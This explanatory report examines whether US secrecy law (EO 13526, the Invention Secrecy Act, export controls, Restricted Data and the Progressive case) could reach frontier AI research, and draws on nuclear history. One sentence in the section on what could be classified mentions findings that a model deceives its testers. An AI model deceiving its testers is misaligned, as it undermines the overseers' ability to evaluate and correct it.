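# Classifying frontier AI research under national security secrecy rules

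## What could be made secret, and how US secrecy rules work

Frontier AI research is the work that produces the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do most of it, and they choose what to publish and what to keep as a trade secret. Should the government make that choice instead, and treat the research as a state secret, as it has treated nuclear weapon design since the 1940s? Under classification, officials would decide which findings only authorised people may see. The people doing the work would need security clearances, and anyone who published a classified finding could go to prison.

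People who want to classify frontier AI research have two aims, which do not always call for the same secrets. One is to keep a lead over rival countries, above all China. The other is to keep dangerous methods away from everybody, including terrorists and careless developers. Mark and Scher (2025) give both reasons in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles. They compare advances in AI algorithms to nuclear science, and computer chips to fissile material. But a rule that shuts out foreign spies also shuts out academics, independent testers, most legislators and the public. How much it shuts them out depends on what the government classifies and under which law.

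### What there is to classify

The narrowest candidate for classification is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model without paying to train it, so companies that sell access to a model over the internet already guard its weights closely. Classifying these companies' weights would take little away from public knowledge, since outsiders don't see them now. It would mostly change who guards the weights and the penalties for stealing them. Some developers, though, publish their weights for anyone to download. Classification would end that practice and the research that outsiders do on the downloaded models.

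Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make models more capable or cheaper to train. A good one may be short enough to fit on a page or to remember. Employees can take it with them when they change jobs, and a second lab may discover it independently. A secrecy rule for methods therefore has to govern what people say to each other, which is much harder under American law than restricting access to a file. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights.

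The results of capability tests, which measure whether a model can, for instance, break into a computer network, could also be made secret. A detailed result may show an attacker what to try, but anyone outside the company would need it to judge whether releasing the model was wise. The White House has already directed several departments to set up a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, in a June 2026 executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

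The case for secrecy looks weakest for safety findings, such as evidence that a model deceives its testers or a way of training it not to. Keeping such findings secret gives little advantage over a rival, unless the aim is for the rival's models to be unsafe, and it leaves the same faults unfixed at other labs. But safety findings are hard to separate from dangerous ones, because a description of how a model's safeguards fail helps both people who fix safeguards and people who want to bypass them.

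The government could also keep a model's existence secret. Labs use some models internally before releasing them, and if rivals and members of Congress have not heard of a model, rivals cannot react to it and Congress cannot ask about it.

### Ordinary classification

A presidential order governs most US government secrets. Barack Obama signed the current one, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. It sets three levels of classification according to the harm that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The power to classify information in the first place belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom that power has been delegated in writing. They must be able to identify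 or describe the expected damage.

The information must also concern one of eight listed subjects. Frontier AI would easily qualify, since the list includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems.

To be classified under the order, information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. Research does not meet this condition when a company pays its own researchers to train a model on computers it owns or rents, because the government neither owns nor ordered the work. An official may be certain that a foreign lab would benefit from the research and still have no power under the order to classify it. If a contractor, licensee or grantee of an agency comes up with information that seems to need classifying, they must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has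 30 days to decide. This procedure covers people who already have a formal tie to the government, and it does not remove the ownership-or-control condition.

Even where the government has control, the order sets limits that would matter for AI. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Basic scientific research not clearly related to national security must stay open. Classification normally has an expiry date. If the official cannot set an earlier one, it lasts ten years, or up to 25 for sensitive material. However, an official may classify a compilation of individually public facts if together they reveal something new and damaging.

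These limits are hard to enforce. Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, but this rule creates no right that a court can enforce. Only people already authorised to hold the information can use the procedure for challenging a classification as improper. An outsider can request a declassification review, but the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist if their existence is itself classified. An agency could use that response to conceal an unannounced model in government hands.

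Most secrets start out "born in the open", as Zhang and Henderson put it in *AI "Born Secret"?*, and become secret only when an official acts. Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Born-secret proposals for AI arise from this contrast because they would cover research that the government neither funds nor controls. Mark and Scher describe a version in which agencies get authority to classify particular kinds of AI research wherever it happens, with penalties for publishing it. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law first.

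### Patents

One existing statute, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, does reach purely private ideas, through the Patent Office. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so a patent on a weapon contains instructions for building it. Congress allowed secrecy orders on patent applications during both world wars, and the 1951 Act extended them into peacetime. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send the ones that match to a defence agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Patent Office issues a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*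 requires only that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

The current list of subjects is classified. A 1971 version, released through a freedom-of-information request, included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents. So an inventor may not expect a secrecy order.

The mildest secrecy orders forbid only export, while the strictest amount to full classification, with secure storage and no disclosure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. In peacetime an order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. Someone who knowingly breaks an order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and can also lose the patent, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. Inventors may claim compensation, but they have to prove a loss on a product they were forbidden to show to customers or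 investors, and courts have rejected such evidence as speculative. In 1980 a congressional committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". Two inventors who sued the Air Force did receive a $63,000 settlement in 2015.

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020, and none of the 356 applied to private inventors. The figures for fiscal 2025 are second-hand. A video, qav2's *Your patent sucks*, gives a total of 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors. A web article, bikepaths' *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, gives the same total and reports that the government imposed 102 orders and lifted 30, a net increase of 72 that exactly matches the rise from the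 official 2024 count. Most orders apply to government inventors and contractors. Few apply to private inventors, although in 1978 those affected included people working on civilian encryption.

Secrecy orders work poorly for AI because the government can impose one only after somebody files a patent application, and a lab that would rather keep a training method to itself never files. An inventor can also publish first and apply within a year, by which time a secrecy order has little left to protect. Nestor argues that the patent reform that took effect in 2013 made this problem worse by widening the exceptions for early disclosure.

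### Exports and contracts

Export controls apply to private companies even when no patent is involved. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad. It can also require one for a "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Release can mean handing over a document, explaining it aloud or letting someone see it. Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. A lab in San Francisco could therefore need a licence to show a design to an engineer on a work visa, but not to show it to an American colleague.

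The export controls apply only to technology on the Commerce Department's lists, or to transactions for which the department has told a company that it needs a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to the list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. The department can still act abruptly. In June 2026 it used these powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. Export law is a poor tool for keeping an idea secret, though, because it leaves Americans free to share the idea with each other and in most cases does not cover technology that a company has made freely available to the public.

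Government contracts come closer to real classification. When an agency pays a lab to do work, the results are produced for the government, which meets the condition that otherwise keeps Executive Order 13526 from applying. The contract can specify which parts are classified and who may work on them, and it can require pre-publication review, in which staff submit their writing to the agency before publishing it. These restrictions cover only what the lab agreed to in the contract. Buying a classified version of a model, for example, does not give an agency control over the research that led to the ordinary version. The agency would have to negotiate for that control, and a large customer may be well placed to do so.

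### How a clearance works

A person can apply for a security clearance only if an agency, or a company that has itself passed a security review, sponsors them for a particular job. The company's review covers foreign ownership, among other things, and AI labs have taken money from investors in many countries. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators, most of whom work for a Pentagon agency, check the answers against records. For Top Secret, they also interview the candidate and people who know the candidate. An adjudicator then weighs the file against thirteen published guidelines and decides whether the person is eligible.

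Under Executive Order 13526, a person can see classified information only if they have been found eligible, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need to know the particular information. The standard agreement binds the signer for life unless the government releases them in writing. The need-to-know rule means that someone with a Top Secret clearance may read only the Top Secret documents their job requires. The most sensitive intelligence stays in specially built rooms where phones are forbidden, and classified computing has to run on systems that keep unauthorised people out. The computing requirement could be the more expensive one for an AI lab, because its experiments run on enormous clusters of chips.

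Clearances normally go only to US citizens, though an order Bill Clinton signed in 1995 allows limited access for non-citizens with special expertise. Frontier labs recruit worldwide, so they would have to move many researchers off classified work or do without them.

The security clearance process is also slow, and a frontier lab can release several models in the time it takes someone to get a Top Secret clearance. In 2004 Congress set a target of 60 days on average for the great majority of cases. In late 2024, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases, the wait was roughly eight months for Top Secret and more than four for Secret.

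The need-to-know rule would be as much of an obstacle for outside safety researchers as the investigation. The order lets agencies waive this rule for historians and former senior officials, but not for a scientist who doubts a company's claim that its model is safe. In an emergency involving an imminent threat to life, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible, which could help once something has gone wrong.

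### A cheaper training method

Suppose an engineer at an American lab finds a way to train an equally good model for half the money. The lab funded the work with its own money, and only a dozen colleagues know about the method. A Chinese competitor would be eager to get it. What could the government do today to keep the method secret?

Executive Order 13526 does not apply to the engineer's method, because the information is not the government's. If the engineer had been working on a government contract, an agency could classify the method and restrict it to people with clearances. But labs can keep general research outside such contracts, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. The lifelong duty of silence does not apply either, because the engineer has no clearance and has signed no agreement with the government.

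If the lab applied for a patent, an agency could use the Invention Secrecy Act to obtain an order barring the dozen people from telling anyone else, including other lab employees, without permission. The lab would then find it hard to use the method. It can avoid this risk entirely by not applying for a patent.

The government could do more with export controls if the method was on the control list or Commerce had notified the lab that it needed a licence. The lab would then have to keep the method from its overseas offices and some of its own staff. Export law would still allow the engineer to explain it to any American, including one who works for a competitor.

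In practice, the lab protects the method through employment contracts, computer security and trade-secret law, under which federal prosecutors can charge someone who steals it for a foreign government. These protections depend on the lab wanting to keep the method secret. Trade-secret law doesn't stop the lab from posting its own method on its website. Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but a cheaper way to train a model would be an unusual reason to declare one.

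## Nuclear weapons information since 1946

The born-secret rule would have covered the engineer's discovery at once, without a contract or patent application, if it had been a cheaper way to enrich uranium rather than a cheaper way to train a model. Congress created the rule in 1946 to carry the secrecy of the wartime atomic bomb project into peacetime. Physicists had started that secrecy earlier, without any official asking them to.

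### Physicists who stopped publishing

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, feared that Germany would build one first. From February 1939 he asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results. Most were willing, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not join, and the plan lapsed. When the scientists raised it again in April 1940, an American admiral told them to censor themselves as they saw fit, because the government would do nothing. By June the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that read papers on fission before journals printed them. It sent the sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers and promised to publish them later under their original dates, so that authors would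 get credit for being first.

Probably the most important paper they withheld reported that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, was suitable, and the Americans built their reactors with it. German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer, so they gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water. They never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the nuclear secrecy rules, suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

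A few people kept one number secret from German rivals who had the wrong value, without any law requiring it. It is less certain how much the German error mattered, because the historian Mark Walker, who studied the German records, found that army officials knew purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive.

The voluntary system also failed to keep some information secret. In 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper on how a reactor could make plutonium, a second possible bomb fuel. Shortly afterwards an American journal printed a Berkeley group's paper that hinted at the same possibility, and the British embassy protested. Withholding papers could also reveal that secret work was under way. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, looked through Western journals and found nothing on fission and nothing by the field's leading scientists. He concluded that the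 Americans had made the work secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme, as a committee of the U.S. Congress recounted in 1980. An AI lab that abruptly stopped publishing on one subject would give its rivals a similar hint.

### What the law covers

The US Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and made everything about it secret, including its existence. After the war many scientists wanted basic research to be free of secrecy again. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill tried to separate basic scientific information, which anyone could publish, from related technical information, which the government could restrict. One witness warned the senators that the two run into each other in "indescribable confusion". News of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States then increased support for secrecy, and Congress gave up on the distinction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nearly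 all atomic information into a new category, Restricted Data, which stayed secret until a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, released it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, still in force, kept the category of Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only information that officials have declassified or moved to another category. A person with no clearance could think up Restricted Data alone and then break the law by passing it on. Zhang and Henderson argue that the rule might even cover an AI model that works out a weapon design from public sources.

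The penalty depends on the discloser's state of mind. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation risks life imprisonment, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2274*. The 1954 Act originally allowed the death penalty. Someone who has reason to believe that the information will be used in that way risks up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000 or both, according to FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 2274*. Under the U.S. Code, the government can also seek an injunction against a person who is about to break the Act, and in 1979 it obtained one against a magazine.

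People who work with Restricted Data need special clearances. The Q clearance covers the whole category, subject to need to know. After the 1954 Act, the Commission added a lesser L clearance for people in industry who needed only Confidential material.

The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to review this information continuously and release whatever they can without "undue risk" to the common defence and security. The stricter 1946 test allowed release only if publication would not harm defence and security, which officials found hard to say of any technical fact. Even under the looser test, information is secret by default. Oscar Ruebhausen, a lawyer who testified to Congress in 1953 for a New York bar association committee, wanted to reverse this so that atomic data would be "born free" outside certain listed subjects, but Congress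 kept the rule.

The 1954 Act also led to a second category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. It mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, including stockpile information and storage sites, and military staff can read it with their ordinary clearances. For decades, officials could not move information from this category back to Restricted Data. In 2011 the energy secretary, Steven Chu, asked Congress for that power because some sensitive design information had ended up with the looser protection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*. Congress agreed in the defence act for fiscal 2013.

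The public can read neither category, so it lost nothing directly. But the government must search its historical records for both kinds of information before releasing them, and removing anything from the second category requires the consent of both the Energy and Defense departments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* lists this among the worst obstacles to releasing old files, and some of the secrets concern depots that no longer exist.

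### When private companies made the secrets

Through the 1950s the born-secret rule rarely affected independent research. Companies worked with Restricted Data under government contracts or access permits and accepted secrecy as a condition. The Commission avoided asking whether the rule also bound companies without contracts or permits, according to a study for the U.S. Congress by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's historian. In 1947 the attorney general had thought that it probably did, but admitted that the wording left room for doubt.

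The question became urgent in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas to separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs. European companies had done much of the recent work, so excluding American companies would have put them at a disadvantage. But centrifuge plants might be small, cheap and easy to hide. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed that year to control information about the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

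The Atomic Energy Commission's staff drafted a regulation that would have required a permit to share what they came to call "Private Restricted Data". Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress would have taken so drastic a step without expressly saying so. The New York City Bar Association called the draft an unconstitutional interference with free speech. When the Commission's lawyers narrowed the definitions to answer the charge of vagueness, colleagues complained that the regulation would now leave some secrets unprotected. In 1969, after five years of this, the commissioners put the regulation aside for further study, and they never issued it. In the meantime, the Commission had simply asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and all four complied.

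The next case involved KMS Industries, a Michigan company. Its consultant Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had once advised the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that lasers could crush a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it fused and gave off energy. KMS hoped to build small power reactors this way, but the method had much in common with the hydrogen bomb. In 1969 Commission officials told Brueckner that the work was classified and had to stop. After meetings with the Commission's leaders, the company was able to continue. The Commission again used a contract under which no money changed hands, which gave it a legal basis for controlling what the company disclosed.

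In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner remembered the Commission as strict but reasonable and put the delay at a few months. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that the letters from the time give a less friendly impression. The Commission also owned the laboratories KMS was competing with. In 1972 scientists at one of them, Livermore, published an account of laser compression that included things Brueckner had not been free to say. Kidder, in *Laser Fusion*, dates Livermore's programme to 1962. Because that work was secret, Brueckner could not know how much of it he was repeating, and a Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing the idea.

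The venture failed for technical reasons, not because of secrecy. By Brueckner's account, the calculations had underestimated the laser energy needed by a factor of about a thousand. But significant parts of the field stayed classified until December 1993, even though they bore on civilian energy as well as weapons. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that researchers in Japan and Germany could get a more detailed look at Livermore's experiments only after that declassification.

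The SILEX case was more orderly. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers since 1992, and an American company bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the energy secretary classified parts of the process. A 1998 regulation, which followed criticism from public interest groups, allows only the secretary or deputy secretary to classify private work, and requires them to do so in writing and tell the public. The owners did not contest the decision, according to Secrecy News (2001). The notice in the Federal Register (2001) describes "certain elements" of the process as secret but does not identify them. When regulators later licensed a plant to use the process, arms control groups objected that it could help weapons spread, but they had to argue this without seeing the classified parts.

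The Federation of American Scientists at first thought SILEX was the only case of its kind, but issued a correction after officials recalled KMS and another laser enrichment technology. The Energy Department has also relaxed the born-secret rule for most new enrichment methods, so researchers may work on them openly until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of bomb material. A rule for AI could similarly apply only once a method had shown a dangerous capability. But someone would have to test for that capability, and developers would have to report the results before publishing them.

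No company in these cases made the government prove in court that the rule covered private research. The companies had reasons to cooperate, since they needed permits, licences or official approval to work in the nuclear business. AI labs depend on the government for much less, so a lab that disliked a secrecy order would have more reason to fight it.

### What secrecy gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, had passed on the design, and other spies supplied further details. Fuchs had been through security checks. In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin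 and the Bomb* (1994), put the gain at one to two years.

These estimates also give a rough idea of what better secrecy could have achieved. If nobody had spied, the United States might have been the only country with the bomb until about 1951. That delay would have had some value, since the Korean War began in 1950. But Soviet scientists could have designed a bomb themselves, and Holloway thought that the shortage of uranium held them back more than any gap in their knowledge.

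The United States also deliberately released some information. Days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth that left out how to build the bomb. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the rules for what the report could include. A fact had to be useful for understanding the project or for science generally, and competent scientists had to already know it or be able to guess it. It also had to be either irrelevant to making bombs or easy enough for about 15 scientists in a good college laboratory to discover within a year.

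Soviet planners learned from the Smyth Report which methods of making bomb material had worked, and this helped them avoid some unsuccessful approaches. One sentence in the first version disclosed that the by-products of fission could stop a reactor's chain reaction. The editors removed it from a later edition, and Soviet translators noticed the omission. Perhaps the most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built at all, which the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed.

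The scientists who wrote the first declassification policy didn't expect secrecy to last. In November 1945 their committee, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years. They thought that about twenty years of it would harm science and so weaken the country "disastrously". The senior reviewers who applied the policy went further in 1946, warning that keeping facts of nature secret for even a year or two would do the country no good.

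Secrecy has looked more useful against countries with fewer scientists and less money. In the 1970s Pakistan got its centrifuge designs from Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor. This suggests the designs were still worth stealing more than a decade after the four governments agreed to protect them. Officials also came to regret releasing some information to promote nuclear power. After India's 1974 nuclear test they worried more about the spread of weapons, and in 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict some information the department had already declassified.

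### What secrecy cost

Secrecy also harmed the bomb project itself, because the need-to-know rule kept scientists from learning what colleagues in other parts of the project had found. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that without this rule the Americans would have realised a year sooner that they could make enough enriched uranium, and would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. This is one critic's guess, but the project did adopt a useful enrichment method late, after two scientists broke the rules to pass on news of the Navy's work.

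Safety information also did not reliably reach the people who needed it. Workers at the enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, handled uranium solutions that could start a chain reaction if too much collected in one place. The chemist Harold Urey testified that they learned of the danger only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. A later account from the plant disputes this and holds that the equipment would have been safe anyway. Either way, the plant had no dependable way to get advice from the people who knew most about the hazard.

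After the war, scientists outside the project had to guess what they could publish. In 1948 the Commission lifted restrictions on most physics and biology but kept them on uranium, plutonium and reactor development. The uncertainty lasted for decades. In 1980, U.S. Congressman Paul McCloskey complained that the government was using the threat of prosecution "to cow scientists" while conceding that a prosecution would probably fail. A vague rule can silence people this way even if no court ever reviews it.

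Secrecy also kept most of the country out of the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. Their report stayed secret until the 1970s, so voters and most of Congress never saw the expert case against it during the debate. The public knew the weapon was under discussion mainly because a senator mentioned it on television. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, though he might have made the same choice after an open debate. Two months later the Commission made *Scientific American* cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

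The worst abuse of secrecy hid medical experiments on people and had little to do with protecting weapons. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body handles it, in most cases without telling them what it was. In an April 1947 memo, the Commission ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Most of the patients never learned the truth. Eileen Welsome, a newspaper reporter, identified several of them in 1993, and a presidential advisory committee documented the programme in 1995, along with thousands of other government radiation experiments. In 1947, the people with access to the documents were the ones who feared lawsuits. Classifying information to avoid embarrassment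 is now banned, but the ban works only if someone with access objects.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, told senators in 1945 that obtaining uranium or plutonium had been its hardest task. A country with stolen blueprints still needed mines, factories and years of work, which limited the damage from a leak. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large cluster of advanced chips. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022. But chips are a weaker barrier than plutonium, because manufacturers sell them in huge numbers for ordinary purposes and cloud companies rent them out by the hour. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, whereas no blueprint lets a country do without bomb material. There is therefore more reason to guard an AI method than there was to guard a bomb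 design, because the barrier that remains after a leak is weaker.

The bomb project employed more than 100,000 people, but only about twenty officials had formal access to information from all its parts. Groves could restrict access this tightly because he controlled the whole project during wartime. Even then, Oppenheimer thought that every physicist in the country had guessed what Los Alamos was doing. Frontier AI knowledge is spread across several competing companies. The government could impose need-to-know rules on all of them, but people who had already left the companies would know much of what it wanted to protect. American law also could not stop Chinese labs from publishing their own discoveries.

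Civilian uses of AI are even harder to separate out. In 1946 atomic energy had almost no commercial market, so classifying the whole field harmed few businesses. Within seven years, companies that wanted to build power reactors were pressing for access, and the Commission's own director of classification told Congress that it was pointless to withhold reactor data that other countries had published. AI already has an industry, and the same training method may improve both a model's medical advice and its ability to break into computers. A definition as broad as that of Restricted Data would therefore cover ordinary software businesses. A narrow definition would face the problem that defeated the rule on private nuclear data, where every attempt to make the wording more precise opened another gap.

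AI secrets also lose their commercial and military value faster than nuclear secrets. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. But when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it didn't publish the training method. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own training method. Four months is about half the recent wait for a Top Secret clearance. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, many AI secrets would lose their value before the government had cleared the people who needed to read them.

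If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone, the age of a secret matters less, because a method for designing a biological weapon stays dangerous even after AI labs have developed newer techniques. But the method would have to stay secret for decades, while better models and cheaper computing made it easier to rediscover. Nuclear secrets have had to last that long too, but very few people can make the fissile material that a nuclear weapon also requires.

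## The Progressive case and whether AI research could lawfully be classified

In 1979, The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, made the government defend the born-secret rule in court. None of the companies whose nuclear research the government restricted ever did so. The magazine's case is the only one in which an American judge has directly ruled on whether the government can stop people from publishing nuclear secrets they worked out for themselves. A born-secret rule for AI would raise the same question.

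### An article about the hydrogen bomb

Howard Morland was a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons who had no security clearance. In February 1979 he finished an article for *The Progressive* that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The article was 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. Morland and his editors maintained that the information was already public and anyone diligent enough could find it. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy did not make the country safer and that citizens needed an open debate about nuclear weapons.

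The managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy for a check of its technical accuracy. Officials there decided that a significant part of it was Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that is secret from creation. They offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March. He later granted a longer injunction and gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

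The government admitted that some of the information was public, but argued that a writer could still create a secret by combining scattered public facts, and that the article also contained a core of previously unpublished information. Hans Bethe, a physicist whose 1950 article on the bomb the Atomic Energy Commission had censored, gave a sworn statement for the government. He thought that only scientists in government weapons programmes knew the design Morland described. Theodore Postol, an expert for the magazine, cited Bethe's 1950 article in support of the opposite view.

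Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, and the country would still need heavy industry and a team of skilled scientists. To show how long a simple idea can elude experts, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who had not fully allowed for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions, an oversight nobody noticed for about a year. He also doubted that the design was as easy to find as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

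He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously harm press freedom, but a later court could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, which no court could reverse. He called this the "disparity of risk". He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Before ruling, Warren offered both sides a compromise that the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. Two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer, all with security clearances, would try to agree on which passages to cut. The parties did not accept this, and he issued the injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before.

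The secret became public within a year of the injunction. Physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory, wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the idea. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the design in a letter to another senator, and a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published it. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article that November.

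The government's lawsuit delayed publication by several months. It also drew far more attention to the article than a small magazine could have, and it showed every foreign weapons programme that Morland had got something important right. No public evidence has since linked the article to any country's hydrogen bomb.

### Why no higher court has ruled

The magazine's appeal was still pending when the *Press Connection* printed Hansen's letter, which left nothing to protect. The Seventh Circuit's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, dated 1 October 1979, consists of the word "dismissed". The Supreme Court had refused to order a faster appeal, but it never ruled on the injunction itself, and Warren's decision binds no other court.

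Other injunction cases are likely to end the same way, because the government has no reason to continue once someone else publishes the secret, and nobody is left to appeal if the author backs down. An AI case could end sooner than Morland's, since rival labs have sometimes reproduced an unpublished method within months.

Criminal trials have not settled the question either. Mark and Scher explain that prosecutors often avoid charging people with leaks because they might have to disclose more secrets to prove the case. Even when a leak includes Restricted Data, prosecutors tend to use espionage law. In 2008, for example, they brought espionage charges against Ben-Ami Kadish, an American accused of giving Israel about 150 documents, some of which contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. As a result, no higher court has upheld or struck down the born-secret rule in its roughly eighty years.

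### The test for stopping publication

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it takes place, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. The modern rule comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers. The Court said that preventing prior restraints was the main purpose of guaranteeing a free press. But it allowed a few exceptions in wartime, when the government could, for instance, stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of soldiers.

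Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of how the United States made its decisions about Vietnam. The newspapers won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In an opinion of only three paragraphs, the Court as a whole found that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification, but did not explain what would have met it.

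The best-known version of the test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart thought publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher cite this wording as if it came from the whole Court. Later judges, including Warren, have used it as a test, but it carries less authority than a majority opinion would.

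Justice William Brennan set a stricter test. He rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture" and required proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like danger to a ship already at sea. But he left open whether the government could suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the government could never stop the press from publishing news.

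Warren found that Morland's article met Stewart's test, but his own account of the facts makes this doubtful. He thought the article could help some unnamed country build a bomb faster, but that country would still have needed years of industrial work. In effect, Warren accepted a lower probability and a longer delay than in the example of the ship at sea, because the possible harm was so great. Anyone who wanted to stop the publication of AI research would have to persuade a court to do the same.

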